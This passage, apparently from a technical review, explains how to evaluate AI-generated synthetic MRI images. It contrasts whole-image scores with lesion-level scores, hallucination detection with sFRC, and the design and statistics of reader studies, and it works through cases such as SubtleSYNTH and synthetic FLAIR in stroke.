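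The starting value in this example is a published average. Dogra, Hu and Kang's *Deep Learning for Synthetic Postcontrast T1-Weighted MRI* (American Journal of Roentgenology, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of virtual contrast in adults. Across 30 models from 15 brain tumour studies, the average SSIM was 0.92 and the average PSNR was 30.6 dB, according to OC Academy's *Can AI Replace Gadolinium Contrast in Routine Brain MRI?* (2026), a summary for doctors. Results varied greatly between studies, partly because researchers prepared the images and calculated the scores differently, so the averages are a poor standard for judging a new model. Studies that scored the tumour separately found a much worse match there than in the brain as a whole.

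Dogra and colleagues consider whole-image scores, separate assessment of the diseased tissue and reader studies all essential before doctors use such images. Only 37% of the studies they reviewed included a formal reader study. The journal also published a comment by Luna (2026), *Synthetic Postcontrast T1-Weighted Imaging: More Promise Than Reality*.

Some researchers nevertheless judge synthetic images by fixed cutoffs. *Better performance of cerebral blood volume images synthesized from arterial spin labeling* rates a PSNR of 30 to 40 dB as good and 20 to 30 dB as bad. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, treat a PSNR above 30 dB as high quality and an MSE below 80 as ideal, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Their two cutoffs are inconsistent, because an MSE of 80 on that scale equals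 a PSNR of 29.1 dB. One of their three types of synthetic image, with an MSE of 72.5 and a PSNR of 29.5 dB, meets the MSE cutoff but not the PSNR cutoff.

### Real-or-fake tests

Many studies also ask radiologists to tell synthetic images from acquired ones. In a typical test from *Contrast-X* (2026), a benchmark for generating contrast-enhanced scans, readers see one scan at a time in random order and say whether it is real. The best possible result for the generator is a reader accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

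Wu and colleagues ran such a test on pituitary adenomas, tumours of the gland below the brain. They trained a CycleGAN to convert T2 images into three kinds of diffusion image: images without diffusion gradients, images with strong gradients, and maps of the apparent diffusion coefficient. Two neuroradiologists with 10 and 12 years of experience each judged 25 acquired and 25 synthetic images of each kind. They recognised only 19.3% of the synthetic images as synthetic.

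That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the radiologists also labelled 16.7% of the acquired images as synthetic. They labelled more than four in five images as real, whether the images were acquired or synthetic. A reader who labels about 18% of images as synthetic at random will recognise about 18% of the synthetic ones. Accuracy is the better measure, and it was 49% for one radiologist and 52% for the other, so they could not tell the two types apart.

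But a realistic image can still be wrong about the patient. A generator that output acquired diffusion images of other people from its training set would pass the test. Readers have no more information about the patient than the discriminator has in unpaired training, and the GAN was already trained to pass this kind of test.

Ratings of image quality have the same weakness. The neuroradiologists gave the synthetic images 2.96 out of 4 for overall quality and 3.19 for diagnostic confidence, compared with 3.12 and 3.26 for the acquired images. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the difference in quality came close (P = 0.051). But a reader can be confident about a lesion that is not there. In the Gustave Roussy study of reduced-dose contrast, radiologists preferred the look of the virtual images but missed nearly half of the lesions on them.

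*Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026) describes a more informative variant. Two breast radiology fellows rated how synthetic each of 130 acquired and 130 synthetic images looked, and also assessed the lesion's shape, margin and internal enhancement. Comparing these assessments between a patient's acquired and synthetic images can show whether the generator reproduced the lesion correctly. However, all the patients had cancer and each image was the slice through the middle of the tumour, so the design could not reveal tumours that the generator added to healthy tissue or small ones that it left out elsewhere.

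### Scores inside the lesion

The simplest improvement is to calculate the same scores only inside the tumour, as outlined by an expert on the acquired image. For the missed metastasis in the example, the MSE inside the outline is 0.25 and the PSNR is 6 dB, compared with 30.5 dB for the whole brain.

Gkotsis, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images in glioma segmentation*, did this for virtual contrast made without an injection. The researchers work for GE HealthCare, which sells gadolinium agents. They used public scans of 335 patients, 259 with high-grade and 76 with low-grade glioma, and tested each patient's images with networks trained on other patients. The three generators, which received T1, T2 and FLAIR images, were a conditional neural field (CoNeS) that takes each voxel's position into account, a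 diffusion model, and a diffusion model that also received the CoNeS image.

For this combined model, PSNR was 27.3 dB on a slice through the tumour, 25.2 dB within the whole tumour and 20.0 dB in the enhancing part. The MSE was therefore about five times as large in the enhancing tissue as on the slice, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the first score comes from one slice and the others from three-dimensional volumes. The ranking is still plausible, since the input provides the least information about the missing scan in the enhancing tissue.

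Scores calculated only inside a lesion outline also miss some errors. The outline comes from the acquired image, so it never includes a lesion that the generator invented in healthy tissue. When a patient has several lesions, the largest supplies most of the voxels and errors in the others have little effect on the score, which is a reason to score each lesion separately. Combining scores can also hide errors. *Lesion-Gated Hybrid Synthesis for Virtual Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI* describes an entry to MAMA-SYNTH, a breast MRI competition that ranks each method on four groups of scores and averages the ranks. A method can therefore offset poor results in the lesion with a realistic background.

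### Measuring and grading tumours on synthetic images

Doctors use contrast-enhanced scans for specific purposes, such as outlining a tumour for radiotherapy, and a test can check whether a synthetic image serves the same purpose. Dohmen and colleagues argue that when the purpose is to find a tumour, a slight difference in healthy tissue hardly matters if the tissue still looks healthy.

Gkotsis and colleagues trained a program to outline gliomas from five sets of images. One set had only T1, T2 and FLAIR images. Another added the acquired contrast-enhanced T1 image, and the other three each added the image from one of the three generators instead. They used the Dice score to compare the program's outlines with the experts'.

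| Image added to T1, T2 and FLAIR | PSNR, slice through tumour | PSNR, enhancing tumour | Dice, enhancing tumour | Dice, tumour core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| CoNeS | 24.3 dB | 17.5 dB | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Diffusion model | 25.1 dB | 17.9 dB | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Combined model | 27.3 dB | 20.0 dB | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Acquired contrast-enhanced T1 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The diffusion model had a higher PSNR than CoNeS both on the slice and inside the enhancing tumour, but its images were much less useful for outlining that tumour. For the tumour core, which is the tumour without the surrounding swelling, the order was reversed.

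The row without a contrast image is needed to interpret the others. For the whole tumour including the swelling, the Dice score was 0.875 without a contrast-enhanced image and 0.878 with an acquired one, because the swelling already shows on FLAIR. All three generators scored about the same on this region, as a blank image would have. The combined model recovered nearly all of the improvement from a real injection in the enhancing part of the tumour, but less than half in the core.

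This result is probably more favourable than a hospital should expect. Gkotsis and colleagues trained a separate outlining program for each set of images, so the program for synthetic images could learn to correct for the generator's consistent errors, for example by treating a faint spot as tumour. A hospital's existing software will usually have been trained on acquired images. Like PSNR, the Dice score gives little weight to small lesions. If the program outlines a tumour of 30 cm³ perfectly and misses a separate metastasis 5 mm across, the patient's score is 0.999.

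The researchers then tested whether classifiers could distinguish high-grade from low-grade gliomas. One type used 18 measurements of the tumour's shape and texture. It had an AUC of 0.83 without contrast, 0.86 to 0.87 with synthetic images and 0.88 with acquired ones. The other, a neural network that read the whole brain scan, had an AUC of 0.78 without contrast, 0.81 to 0.82 with synthetic images and 0.82 with acquired ones. No difference between synthetic and acquired images was statistically significant. Gkotsis and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images largely preserve the information needed for grading.

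There are two reasons to discount this conclusion. First, the study included only 76 low-grade tumours, so it could have missed a meaningful difference. The first classifier graded 60% of them correctly using measurements from the acquired images, compared with 47% using the combined model's images. Second, the neural network was poor at the task even with acquired images. It was right in 69% of patients, while labelling every tumour high-grade would have been right in 77%. Dohmen and colleagues warn that comparing a program's results on reference and synthetic images is pointless if it fails on the reference images.

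The researchers found the most serious errors when they looked at individual patients. The diffusion model drew a bright ring, a typical feature of high-grade glioma, around a low-grade tumour. In another patient, all three generators almost entirely missed a small lesion at the back of the brain. In a third, who had already had surgery, all three missed a small enhancing area at the edge of the cavity. This area suggested that the tumour was growing back, and treatment would have depended on it. Medical physicists rather than radiologists reviewed the images, and the researchers did not count how often such errors occurred. Gkotsis and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images cannot replace acquired ones.

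In a 2021 study in The Lancet Digital Health, Jayachandran Preetha, Vollmuth and colleagues in Heidelberg trained a network to generate contrast-enhanced images from scans without contrast. Medicom's *Synthetic MRI may help reduce gadolinium use in brain tumor management* reports that they tested the images for assessing how brain tumours respond to treatment.

Response depends on how the enhancing volume changes between visits, so the consistency of the error matters more than its size. Suppose a tumour grows by 30%, from 10 to 13 cm³. If the synthetic images always show it 10% too small, the measured volumes are 9 and 11.7 cm³ and the increase is still 30%. If the error varies between 10% too small and 10% too large, the measured increase can be anywhere from 6% to 59%. A correct total volume can also conceal mistakes, as when a generator erases 1 cm³ of tumour in one place and adds 1 cm³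 in another.

A standard of truth other than an image gives a better test of synthetic images. Wu and colleagues used their synthetic diffusion images to predict whether a pituitary tumour was soft or fibrous, which affects how difficult it is to remove, and checked the predictions against what the surgeon had found. In 51 test patients, the AUC was 0.61 with measurements from the T2 image, 0.84 with measurements from all three synthetic images and 0.86 with the acquired diffusion images. The synthetic images were generated from the T2 image, so by the data processing inequality the generator can only have made information already in that image easier to measure. The test supports using these images to judge tumour consistency, but it did not assess whether they would show a stroke.

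### Looking for local errors with sFRC

A test for one purpose can miss an error that matters for another, and hallucinations are hard to predict. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a method that searches the whole image for local errors. They all work at the FDA, but the article does not represent the agency's policy. They had first calculated SSIM and two other common scores on small patches instead of whole images, but found no pattern that separated hallucinated patches from correct ones.

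Their method, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), treats each patch as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. A ring $q_i$ contains all the patterns of about the same fineness, and for each ring the method calculates

$$FRC(q_i) = \frac{\sum_{q\in q_i} F_1(q)\,F_2^{*}(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q\in q_i}|F_1(q)|^2\;\sum_{q\in q_i}|F_2(q)|^2}}$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the strengths and positions of the patterns in the network's patch and the reference patch, and the star denotes the complex conjugate. The result is 1 when the patterns agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Coarse patterns nearly always agree, because they amount to a blurred version of the patch. The finest ones rarely do, because they are mostly noise. Hallucinations tend to show in between. The procedure is as follows:

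1. Researchers choose a patch size and a minimum correlation. For brain MRI, Kc and colleagues used patches of 48 × 48 pixels and a minimum of 0.75.
2. They collect patches that are known to contain hallucinations, either because experts have marked them or because a mathematical analysis of the scan identifies them.
3. For each of these patches they find the fineness at which the correlation drops below the minimum.
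4. They set a cutoff just above the highest of these values.
5. The program moves across new images and flags every patch whose correlation drops below the minimum at or before the cutoff.

Kc and colleagues tried this on T1 brain scans of five children, using one child to set the cutoff and the other four for testing. They simulated an accelerated scan that collects a third of the data, then used a network trained on adult scans to clean up the images.

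| Image | PSNR | SSIM | Patches flagged, of 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, standard reconstruction | 30.5 dB | 0.96 | 2 |
| A third of the data, standard reconstruction | 27.7 dB | 0.92 | 60 |
| A third of the data, with the network | 28.2 dB | 0.93 | 43 |

The network's SSIM was only 0.03 below that of the full scan, but the program flagged 43 of the network's patches, compared with two from the full scan. The researchers and a medical officer reviewed the flagged patches and found anomalies in the vast majority, such as thickened grey matter or a missing fold of the cortex. Not all of these would affect a diagnosis.

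In a second experiment, two GANs sharpened CT images of one patient. The GAN with the higher PSNR (36.1 dB versus 33.7 dB) had more flagged patches (901 versus 787 of 12,032), though some of the extra flags may have been false alarms.

Kc and colleagues did not test sFRC on conversion between sequences, where it would be harder to set up. In an accelerated scan, the share of data collected indicates how much detail the network ought to get right, which gives a starting point for the cutoff. A sequence that was never acquired has no such share, so developers would have to set the cutoff using hallucinations marked by experts. The formula also divides by the overall strength of both patches, so a patch with the right pattern at half the brightness still scores 1, and weak enhancement that fills a whole patch could escape notice.

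sFRC missed some errors, including distorted folds of the cortex, even in the experiments it was tuned for. When it missed an error in one CT slice, it often caught it in a neighbouring slice. Its main limitation is that it needs a reference image. Developers can run it on test patients who also had the sequence acquired, and a hospital can run it while it still acquires the sequence, but once the hospital stops, sFRC can no longer check any patient's image.

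## Testing whether radiologists reach the same diagnosis

Searching for local errors shows where two images differ, but not whether the differences would change a radiologist's conclusion. To test that, radiologists have to read synthetic and acquired images of the same patients, and researchers have to compare their answers. Many tests with radiologists don't do this. *GliomaINK* (2026), for example, describes a generator that can make a contrast-enhanced T1 image from a T2 image alone. Radiologists rated how faithfully its images depicted the disease, and it scored 3.62 and 3.70 in two evaluations, against 2.42 and 3.45 for pix2pix. These ratings don't show whether a radiologist would have diagnosed the patients correctly.

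### Designing the study

A reader study needs a diagnostic question, such as whether the patient has a metastasis or whether a stroke is recent enough to treat, and its result applies only to that question. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021) write in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* that a new method has to match the old one for every type of information the old one provides. In their example, T1 images of a worn spine are also used to check the bone marrow for disease, so a protocol without T1 has to show marrow disease some other way. By the same rule, good results on multiple sclerosis do not justify using synthetic FLAIR to look for tumours.

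The reference standard, the answer counted as correct, should come from something other than the images under test, such as surgery, a tissue sample or later scans. Suppose the acquired image is used as the reference instead, and 100 patients have a tumour. The acquired image shows the tumour in 90 of them, and the synthetic image shows it in 88 of those 90 and none of the other ten. The synthetic image has a sensitivity of 98% measured against the acquired image, but its true sensitivity is 88%. Omoumi and Obuchowski warn that using the old test as the reference usually grossly exaggerates a new test's accuracy, because the two often make similar errors. A generator trained to reproduce acquired images is especially likely to repeat their errors. This approach can also be unfair to the new test, since every disagreement counts against it even when the acquired image was wrong.

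Consecutive patients reflect daily practice, but few of them have any one disease, so researchers usually add patients who do. The sample then needs small and faint lesions, which generators tend to lose, and enough healthy people to show whether generators add lesions that aren't there. If someone picks the cases by looking at the acquired images, the sample may include too many obvious lesions and too few difficult ones. A sample can also lack the decisive finding. In *Synthetic MRI for stroke*, none of the 43 patients had a lesion with a DWI-FLAIR mismatch, so the study could not test whether computed FLAIR images preserve that sign.

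Radiologists differ from one another, often by more than the image types do. Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, an FDA tutorial, recommends analysing many readers and many cases together, so that the result applies to other radiologists and other patients. The uncertainty in the measured effect of swapping images then has three parts,

$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{V_R}{R} + \frac{V_C}{N} + \frac{V_{RC}}{R\,N}$$

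where $R$ is the number of readers and $N$ the number of cases. $V_R$ describes how much the effect of the swap varies between readers, $V_C$ how much it varies between cases, and $V_{RC}$ covers the remaining variation. With four readers, the first part stays at $V_R/4$ however many patients take part. Obuchowski (2000) found that researchers can reduce the number of patients by adding readers and vice versa, but that four readers are usually too few when readers vary widely. The two readers in the five-centre test of reduced-dose contrast differed that much in how many metastases they lost on the synthetic images.

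Each reader normally sees every patient twice, once with each image type, and a reader who remembers a tumour from the acquired image may report it on the synthetic one from memory. A washout period between the two sessions reduces this risk. *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations* reports that readers at two centres confidently recognised on average only 2.5 and 4.9 of 20 repeated images, which is close to guessing, though they did better with striking abnormalities. Evans (2015) found that radiologists' memory for radiographs fell to chance after weeks. A month is therefore reasonable for ordinary cases, but readers may remember an unusual tumour for longer. Half of the patients should appear first with the synthetic image and half with the acquired one, so that any remaining memory does not favour one type.

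Researchers also have to decide whether readers see the synthetic image alone or with the patient's other sequences. Reading it alone tests the image itself. Reading it with the others is closer to practice, but the other sequences may be enough for the diagnosis. Researchers can check this by adding a third arm in which readers see only the other sequences. If readers do just as well in that arm, these patients did not need the missing sequence, and the study provides little evidence about the synthetic image.

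### Superiority, non-inferiority and interchangeability

Before radiologists read any scans, the researchers have to state what they want to prove and how much worse than the acquired images the synthetic ones may perform. If they choose that limit after seeing the results, they can always pick one that the synthetic images meet.

| Claim | What the study has to show | Needs a reference standard |
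|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Readers are more accurate with the synthetic image, by more than chance would explain | Yes |
| Non-inferiority | Any loss of accuracy is smaller than a limit set in advance | Yes |
| Interchangeability | Swapping the images adds less disagreement between readers than a limit set in advance | No |

The study of boosted full-dose images in patients with metastases tested for superiority, since a hospital gains nothing from processing an acquired image unless readers find more on it. An image that replaces a scan usually only has to be non-inferior or equivalent. To test non-inferiority, researchers calculate the difference between the synthetic and acquired images in a measure such as sensitivity, with a confidence interval. The synthetic images pass if the largest loss in the interval is smaller than the limit. If their sensitivity is 3 points lower, with an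 interval from 9 points lower to 3 points higher, they pass with a limit of 10 points and fail with a limit of 5.

Because that interval includes zero, many papers would report the result as "no significant difference". *How to demonstrate similarity by using noninferiority and equivalence statistical testing* explains that a lack of significance does not demonstrate similarity. Smaller studies are more likely to find no significant difference.

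Non-inferiority tests also compare totals. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with indistinguishable inputs have a lesion. A generator that draws one in a random 30 of them gives readers the right total but the wrong answer in 42 patients on average. Interchangeability tests would detect these errors because they compare answers patient by patient. Two methods are interchangeable if measurements from different methods are as similar as repeated measurements from the same one. Barnhart and Haber relate this to the rules for judging whether two versions of a drug are equivalent.

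Agreement between diagnoses from synthetic and acquired images is not enough to judge the synthetic images, because radiologists also disagree when they look at identical images. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026), four radiologists compared synthetic and acquired contrast-enhanced images in 40 non-brain cases. Mean agreement was 69.8%. This could be poor or as good as can be expected, depending on how often the four would have agreed using acquired images alone.

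The interchangeability statistic, called the individual equivalence index, builds in that baseline. *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* (2014) defines it as

$$\gamma = E\big(Y_{iTj}-Y_{iRj'}\big)^2 - E\big(Y_{iRj}-Y_{iRj'}\big)^2$$

where $Y$ is a reader's answer, $i$ the patient, $T$ the new test, $R$ the existing one, and $j$ and $j'$ two different readers. If the answers are yes (1) or no (0), each squared difference is 1 when the readers disagree and 0 when they agree. The first term is then how often two readers disagree when one of them has the new image, and the second how often they disagree when both have the old one. For diagnoses in several categories, researchers count disagreements in the same way. The tests are interchangeable if $\gamma$ is below the limit $\theta_I$.

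Suppose that two readers using acquired images agree on the diagnosis in 80 of 100 patients, but in only 77 when one of them uses the synthetic image. The index is then 3%. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* estimates its uncertainty by repeating the calculation 1,000 times on patients drawn at random, with repeats, from the original sample. The 2014 paper illustrates why the calculation matters with two ways of measuring the aortic valve on CT. They agreed in 87.6% of cases, but switching from one to the other would have increased the frequency of disagreement by 1.7% to 12.2%.

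The index has a weakness of its own. Let $p$ be the chance that a reader is right with the acquired image and $q$ the chance with the synthetic one, and suppose that readers make their mistakes independently. For a yes-or-no question, some algebra gives

$$\gamma = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

If readers are right 90% of the time with the acquired image, a 10-point drop in accuracy with the synthetic image gives an index of 8%. If they are right 70% of the time, the same drop gives 4%, and if they are guessing, it gives 0%. Unreliable readers can therefore make a poor synthetic image look interchangeable. A study that reports the index should also report how accurate its readers were, or at least how often they agreed on acquired images.

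### The two SubtleSYNTH studies

The clearest public example is SubtleSYNTH, a product from the US company Subtle Medical that uses a neural network to generate STIR images of the spine from T1 and T2 images. On its *SubtleSYNTH* page, the company advertises it as a "Zero-Minute STIR" that lets hospitals skip acquiring one. The FDA (2024) published the company's summary of its evidence with the clearance letter.

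The summary describes two interchangeability studies that used the same 104 cases, with at least four readers each. Subtle Medical chose the cases from a pool of 269 to cover a variety of scanners, field strengths and ages, and an in-house radiologist assigned each one to a category. There were 20 cases of trauma and 12 each of degenerative disease, infection, cord lesion, non-cord lesion, vascular disease, haemorrhage and normal spine. The company had used none of them to train the network. In the first session, readers saw half of the cases as synthetic STIR and half as acquired STIR, and at least a month later they saw the other version of each case. They sorted each case into one of the eight categories and named secondary conditions. Readers in Study A had only the STIR image, while those in Study B also had all the patient's other sequences.

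The limit was 10%, and both studies met it.

| Study | What readers saw | Index (95% confidence interval) | Same, by resampling patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | STIR alone | 2.12% (−1.31% to 5.88%) | 2.17% (−0.25% to 4.87%) |
| B | STIR with the other sequences | 0.63% (−4.19% to 5.9%) | 0.64% (−3.34% to 4.50%) |

Replacing the acquired image with the synthetic one would add about two disagreements per 100 patients in Study A and fewer than one in Study B. The data are compatible with an increase of up to about six per 100. Negative values mean the replacement would make readers agree more often.

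The design is good in several respects. Study A is the harder test of the image, and the two methods of analysis give nearly the same answer. But the 10% limit is generous. With eight categories, two readers who are both wrong need not choose the same wrong answer, so the index equals the loss of accuracy multiplied by a factor between $2p-1$ and $p$. If readers are right 80% of the time with acquired STIR, an index of 10% corresponds to a loss of 12.5 to 17 percentage points. Even the interval's upper end, 5.9%, would correspond to a loss of 7 to 10 points.

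Study B did not include an arm without any STIR image, so part of its good result may come from the T1 and T2 images, which are also the network's only information about the patient. Neither study had an independent reference standard. The in-house radiologist's labels served to balance the sample, and the index compares readers only with one another. Most cases had more than one condition, and readers could disagree about which was the main one, despite the company's advice on priorities. Such disagreement is unrelated to the image and makes the index less sensitive to real errors.

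The summary also words the criterion oddly, saying that a study succeeded if its index was "not significantly greater than 10%". Taken literally, a very small study would nearly always succeed, because its interval would be wide enough to include 10%. The overall results do pass the proper, stricter test, which requires the whole interval to be below 10%, since both intervals end below 6%. The summary states that every category and scanner manufacturer met the criterion but gives no figures for them, so it is unclear whether the single categories pass the stricter test.

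### How many cases it takes to rule out misses

Twelve cases per category are too few to reveal an occasional failure. If an image type causes a miss in a share $m$ of patients, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ patients is $(1-m)^n$. Researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves

$$m \le 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Cases, none of them missed | Highest miss rate still compatible |
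|---|---|
| 12 (most SubtleSYNTH categories) | 22% |
| 20 (trauma) | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 104 (all categories together) | 2.8% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if every reader had recognised all 12 infections on the synthetic images, the true miss rate for infection could be more than one in five. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to 1% takes about 300 cases of a disease with no misses, or about 470 with one. The same arithmetic applies to invented findings in healthy people, and the SubtleSYNTH studies included 12 healthy people.

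Adding readers does not make up for having few cases. Four readers looking at 12 cases produce 48 readings, but if the network has erased a lesion, all four will miss it. Combining the categories does not help either, because a network can reproduce degenerative disease perfectly but fail to reproduce infections, and the overall index would hardly change. If readers always agreed about every other category and using synthetic images led to a new disagreement in a quarter of the 12 infections, that would be three cases in 104, or 2.9%, well within the limit.

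An earlier trial of the same software had somewhat more readers and a similar number of cases. In *Deep Learning-Generated Synthetic MR Imaging STIR Spine Images Are Superior*, Tanenbaum, Bash and colleagues (2023) gave five radiologists 110 examinations of 93 patients. A neuroradiologist who took no part in the reading had selected them at random from 328 and sorted them into five disease categories and a healthy one. Replacing acquired with synthetic STIR would lower agreement on the diagnosis by 3.23%, which was within the limit, but raise it by 1.9% for trauma. The authors include staff of Subtle Medical.

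*The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* (Fransen, Roest and colleagues, 2025) reviews the published evidence for 14 products that shorten MR scans. SubtleSYNTH is the only one that generates a missing sequence. The reviewers found one article on it, the trial of Tanenbaum and colleagues. They rated its evidence as medium, the level for studies that measure diagnostic value on existing scans or measure only indirect signs of it, such as readers' confidence. In that trial, radiologists scored the synthetic images half a point higher for quality on a five-point scale but agreed less often about the disease. Fransen and colleagues point out that a study of visual quality alone would have missed the fall in agreement.

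None of the 21 articles in the review analysed hallucinations, and none tested a product prospectively in more than 100 patients. The review covers articles published up to June 2024, with at most three per product. Fransen and colleagues argue that only large diagnostic studies can reveal hallucinations, because these errors are infrequent.

Synthetic images can perform well overall and still fall short on the findings where errors matter most. *Generating Virtual Short Tau Inversion Recovery (STIR) Images* describes a conditional GAN for the spine, trained on 612 examinations. Six senior radiologists could hardly tell its images from acquired ones, with error rates between 39% and 58%. They then completed a structured report of 15 findings for 141 synthetic or acquired series. The synthetic images were equivalent to the acquired ones for 13 findings. The two exceptions were the number of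 bright vertebrae (P = 0.08) and bone metastases (P = 0.055), which radiologists often look for on STIR images of the spine. In a test of equivalence, a small P value is evidence that the images match, so these two narrowly failed.

### Synthetic FLAIR in acute stroke

Generative networks have been tested most thoroughly as a replacement for a brain sequence when readers judge the DWI-FLAIR mismatch, the sign that a stroke is recent. For *Synthetic FLAIR as a Substitute for FLAIR Sequence in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2022), researchers trained a GAN on 1,134 scans, and four readers judged the mismatch on 282 others using both synthetic and acquired FLAIR. *Multicenter validation of synthetic FLAIR as a substitute for FLAIR sequence* repeated the test with five blinded readers and scans from 125 MRI machines.

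| | 2022 study | Multicentre study |
|---|---|---|
| Test scans | 282 | 207 |
| Agreement between readers, acquired FLAIR (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Agreement between readers, synthetic FLAIR (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement between synthetic and acquired, after consensus (kappa) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Strokes under 4.5 hours recognised, acquired | 107 of 131 (82%) | 60 of 71 (85%) |
| Strokes under 4.5 hours recognised, synthetic | 111 of 131 (85%) | 59 of 71 (83%) |
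| Older strokes recognised as such, acquired | 96 of 104 (92%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |
| Older strokes recognised as such, synthetic | 96 of 104 (92%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |

Both studies had an independent reference standard, the time symptoms began, for patients in whom it was known. Of the tests described so far, these come closest to the ideal design. The results are also consistent with the input, because the diffusion scan includes a T2-weighted measurement of the same tissue.

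Neither study was designed to show non-inferiority, however. Both found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity, which is weaker evidence. In the multicentre study, the P value of 0.56 for sensitivity implies that the two image types led to different answers in only three of the 71 early strokes. The true sensitivity with synthetic FLAIR could then be from about 6 percentage points lower to about 3 points higher than with acquired FLAIR. This range is narrow for such a small group and would have met a non-inferiority limit of 10 points.

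The agreement figures of 0.88 and 0.85 are harder to interpret because they compare the readers' consensus on one image type with their consensus on the other, and consensus reduces the effect of individual mistakes. In practice, one doctor reads one image, often at night. An interchangeability test would have compared single readers, one using synthetic FLAIR and the other using acquired FLAIR.

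Both studies also tested only the mismatch. In an emergency, doctors also use FLAIR to look for old strokes, bleeding around the brain and other diseases that imitate a stroke, and by Omoumi and Obuchowski's rule each of these uses needs its own test. Developers can avoid this issue by predicting only the mismatch instead of generating an image, as Benzakoun and colleagues did, because nobody could mistake that prediction for a complete FLAIR examination.

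### Reader studies of physics-based images

Physics-based synthetic MRI of the brain has been tested in prospective reader studies, whereas both studies of synthetic FLAIR in stroke used existing scans. Because physics-based synthesis works from measurements of the tissue itself, its results are a useful benchmark for generative networks. AJNR Blog's *Synthetic MRI for Clinical Neuroimaging* summarises an early non-inferiority trial in which seven neuroradiologists read 1,526 images from 109 people and found the quality of the synthetic images broadly similar to that of conventional ones.

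In *Neuroimaging Reader Study on Clinical Sensitivity and Specificity Using Synthetic MRI*, Miller, Lefkowitz and colleagues (2025) studied diagnosis rather than image quality. They scanned 189 people at several centres with both conventional sequences and the newer three-dimensional version of synthetic MRI, and five neuroradiologists read the images without knowing the diagnoses.

| | Computed images | Conventional images |
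|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, average | 66% | 68% |
| Sensitivity, range across readers | 58% to 73% | 58% to 75% |
| Specificity, average | 85% | 85% |
| Specificity, range across readers | 72% to 98% | 77% to 94% |

Sensitivity differed by 15 percentage points or more between readers but by only two between image types, so a patient's result depended more on who read the scan than on the type of image. The low sensitivity with conventional images, 68%, also makes a difference between image types harder to detect. Under the formula for the interchangeability index, a drop in sensitivity from 68% to 58% increases disagreement among patients with disease by only 3.6 points.

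The manufacturer, SyntheticMR, sponsored the study. According to the trial registration, SyntheticMR's *Comparative Study of Conventional MR Images With Synthetically Reconstructed MR Images*, the study had enough participants to demonstrate non-inferiority. It excluded people who needed urgent care, people whose injuries or disabilities would interfere with the scan, and adults who needed anaesthesia. Some of these patients would benefit most from a shorter examination. The published conclusions cover T1 and T2 images, and other studies have had more trouble with FLAIR.

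The Lucerne study by von Hessling and colleagues is much smaller, with 31 patients and three readers, but it describes what readers found difficult. On computed FLAIR, both experienced neuroradiologists reported bright white-matter spots in two patients who had none on the conventional images, and one of them did so in two more. Every false spot lay where the cortex meets the surrounding fluid. The software does not fully suppress the signal from that fluid, and readers rated the contrast between fluid and cortex 28 points lower on a 100-point scale than on conventional FLAIR. All the computed images also showed a thin bright rim along the surface of the brain, which could hide or imitate a bleed under the skull.

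Readers also could not rely on a familiar sign of blocked vessels. In conventional T2 images, fast-flowing blood in large arteries and veins looks black, so a grey vessel can be the first hint of a blockage. The synthetic images often showed healthy vessels as grey. Von Hessling and colleagues warn that a normal-looking vessel on these images does not exclude a blockage.

The readers rated the computed images as less affected by head movement. This advantage is uncertain because patients always had the computed scan second, when they may have been calmer. Thirteen patients had received contrast agent before the conventional FLAIR and only three before the computed scan, which may also have influenced the ratings. The study measured readers' impressions and agreement but did not independently check who had disease.

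The experienced readers reported more spots that were not there than the resident did. Von Hessling and colleagues suggest that the experienced readers applied habits from conventional images to images that behave differently. The results of any reader study of a new image type therefore depend on how much practice the readers have had with it, and researchers should report this. Untrained readers may perform worse than they would after a few months of using the images, and readers trained by the manufacturer may perform better than those in an ordinary department.

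### What a prospective trial with patient outcomes would add

The readings in a reader study don't affect the patient's care. Readers usually work without time pressure, often without the medical history, and on a sample where disease is more common than in their daily work. A prospective trial could randomly assign patients to an examination with the acquired sequence or to a shorter one with the synthetic image, and then follow them. For stroke, the outcomes could be disability after three months and the number of bleeds after thrombolysis. For tumours, the outcome could be the number of lesions found later that were already visible on an acquired scan. The trial would also record how often doctors distrust the synthetic image and call the patient back for the acquired one, which would cancel the time saved.

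A trial to test whether synthetic images lead to more serious diagnostic errors would have to be large. Suppose 1% of patients suffer such an error with acquired images and a hospital wants to rule out a rise to 2%. The trial would need about 1,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of accepting the synthetic image if it is equally good and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting it. The number rises quickly if serious errors are rarer or the limit is stricter.

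Capital Medical University's *Multi-center Study of Artificial Intelligence Model for Gadolinium-based Contrast Agent Reduction* (MAGNET), a prospective study of virtual contrast, is recruiting in China and plans to include 3,000 patients with suspected or known brain disease. Patients have scans before the injection, after 10% or 25% of the usual dose, and after the full dose. Neural networks will generate full-dose images from the earlier scans. The researchers want to find out in which patients, and at which follow-up visits, doctors could reduce or omit the contrast agent without affecting diagnosis or the assessment of treatment. A smaller study using 20% of the dose planned to enrol 101 people, but the trial listing site MedPath shows it as withdrawn.

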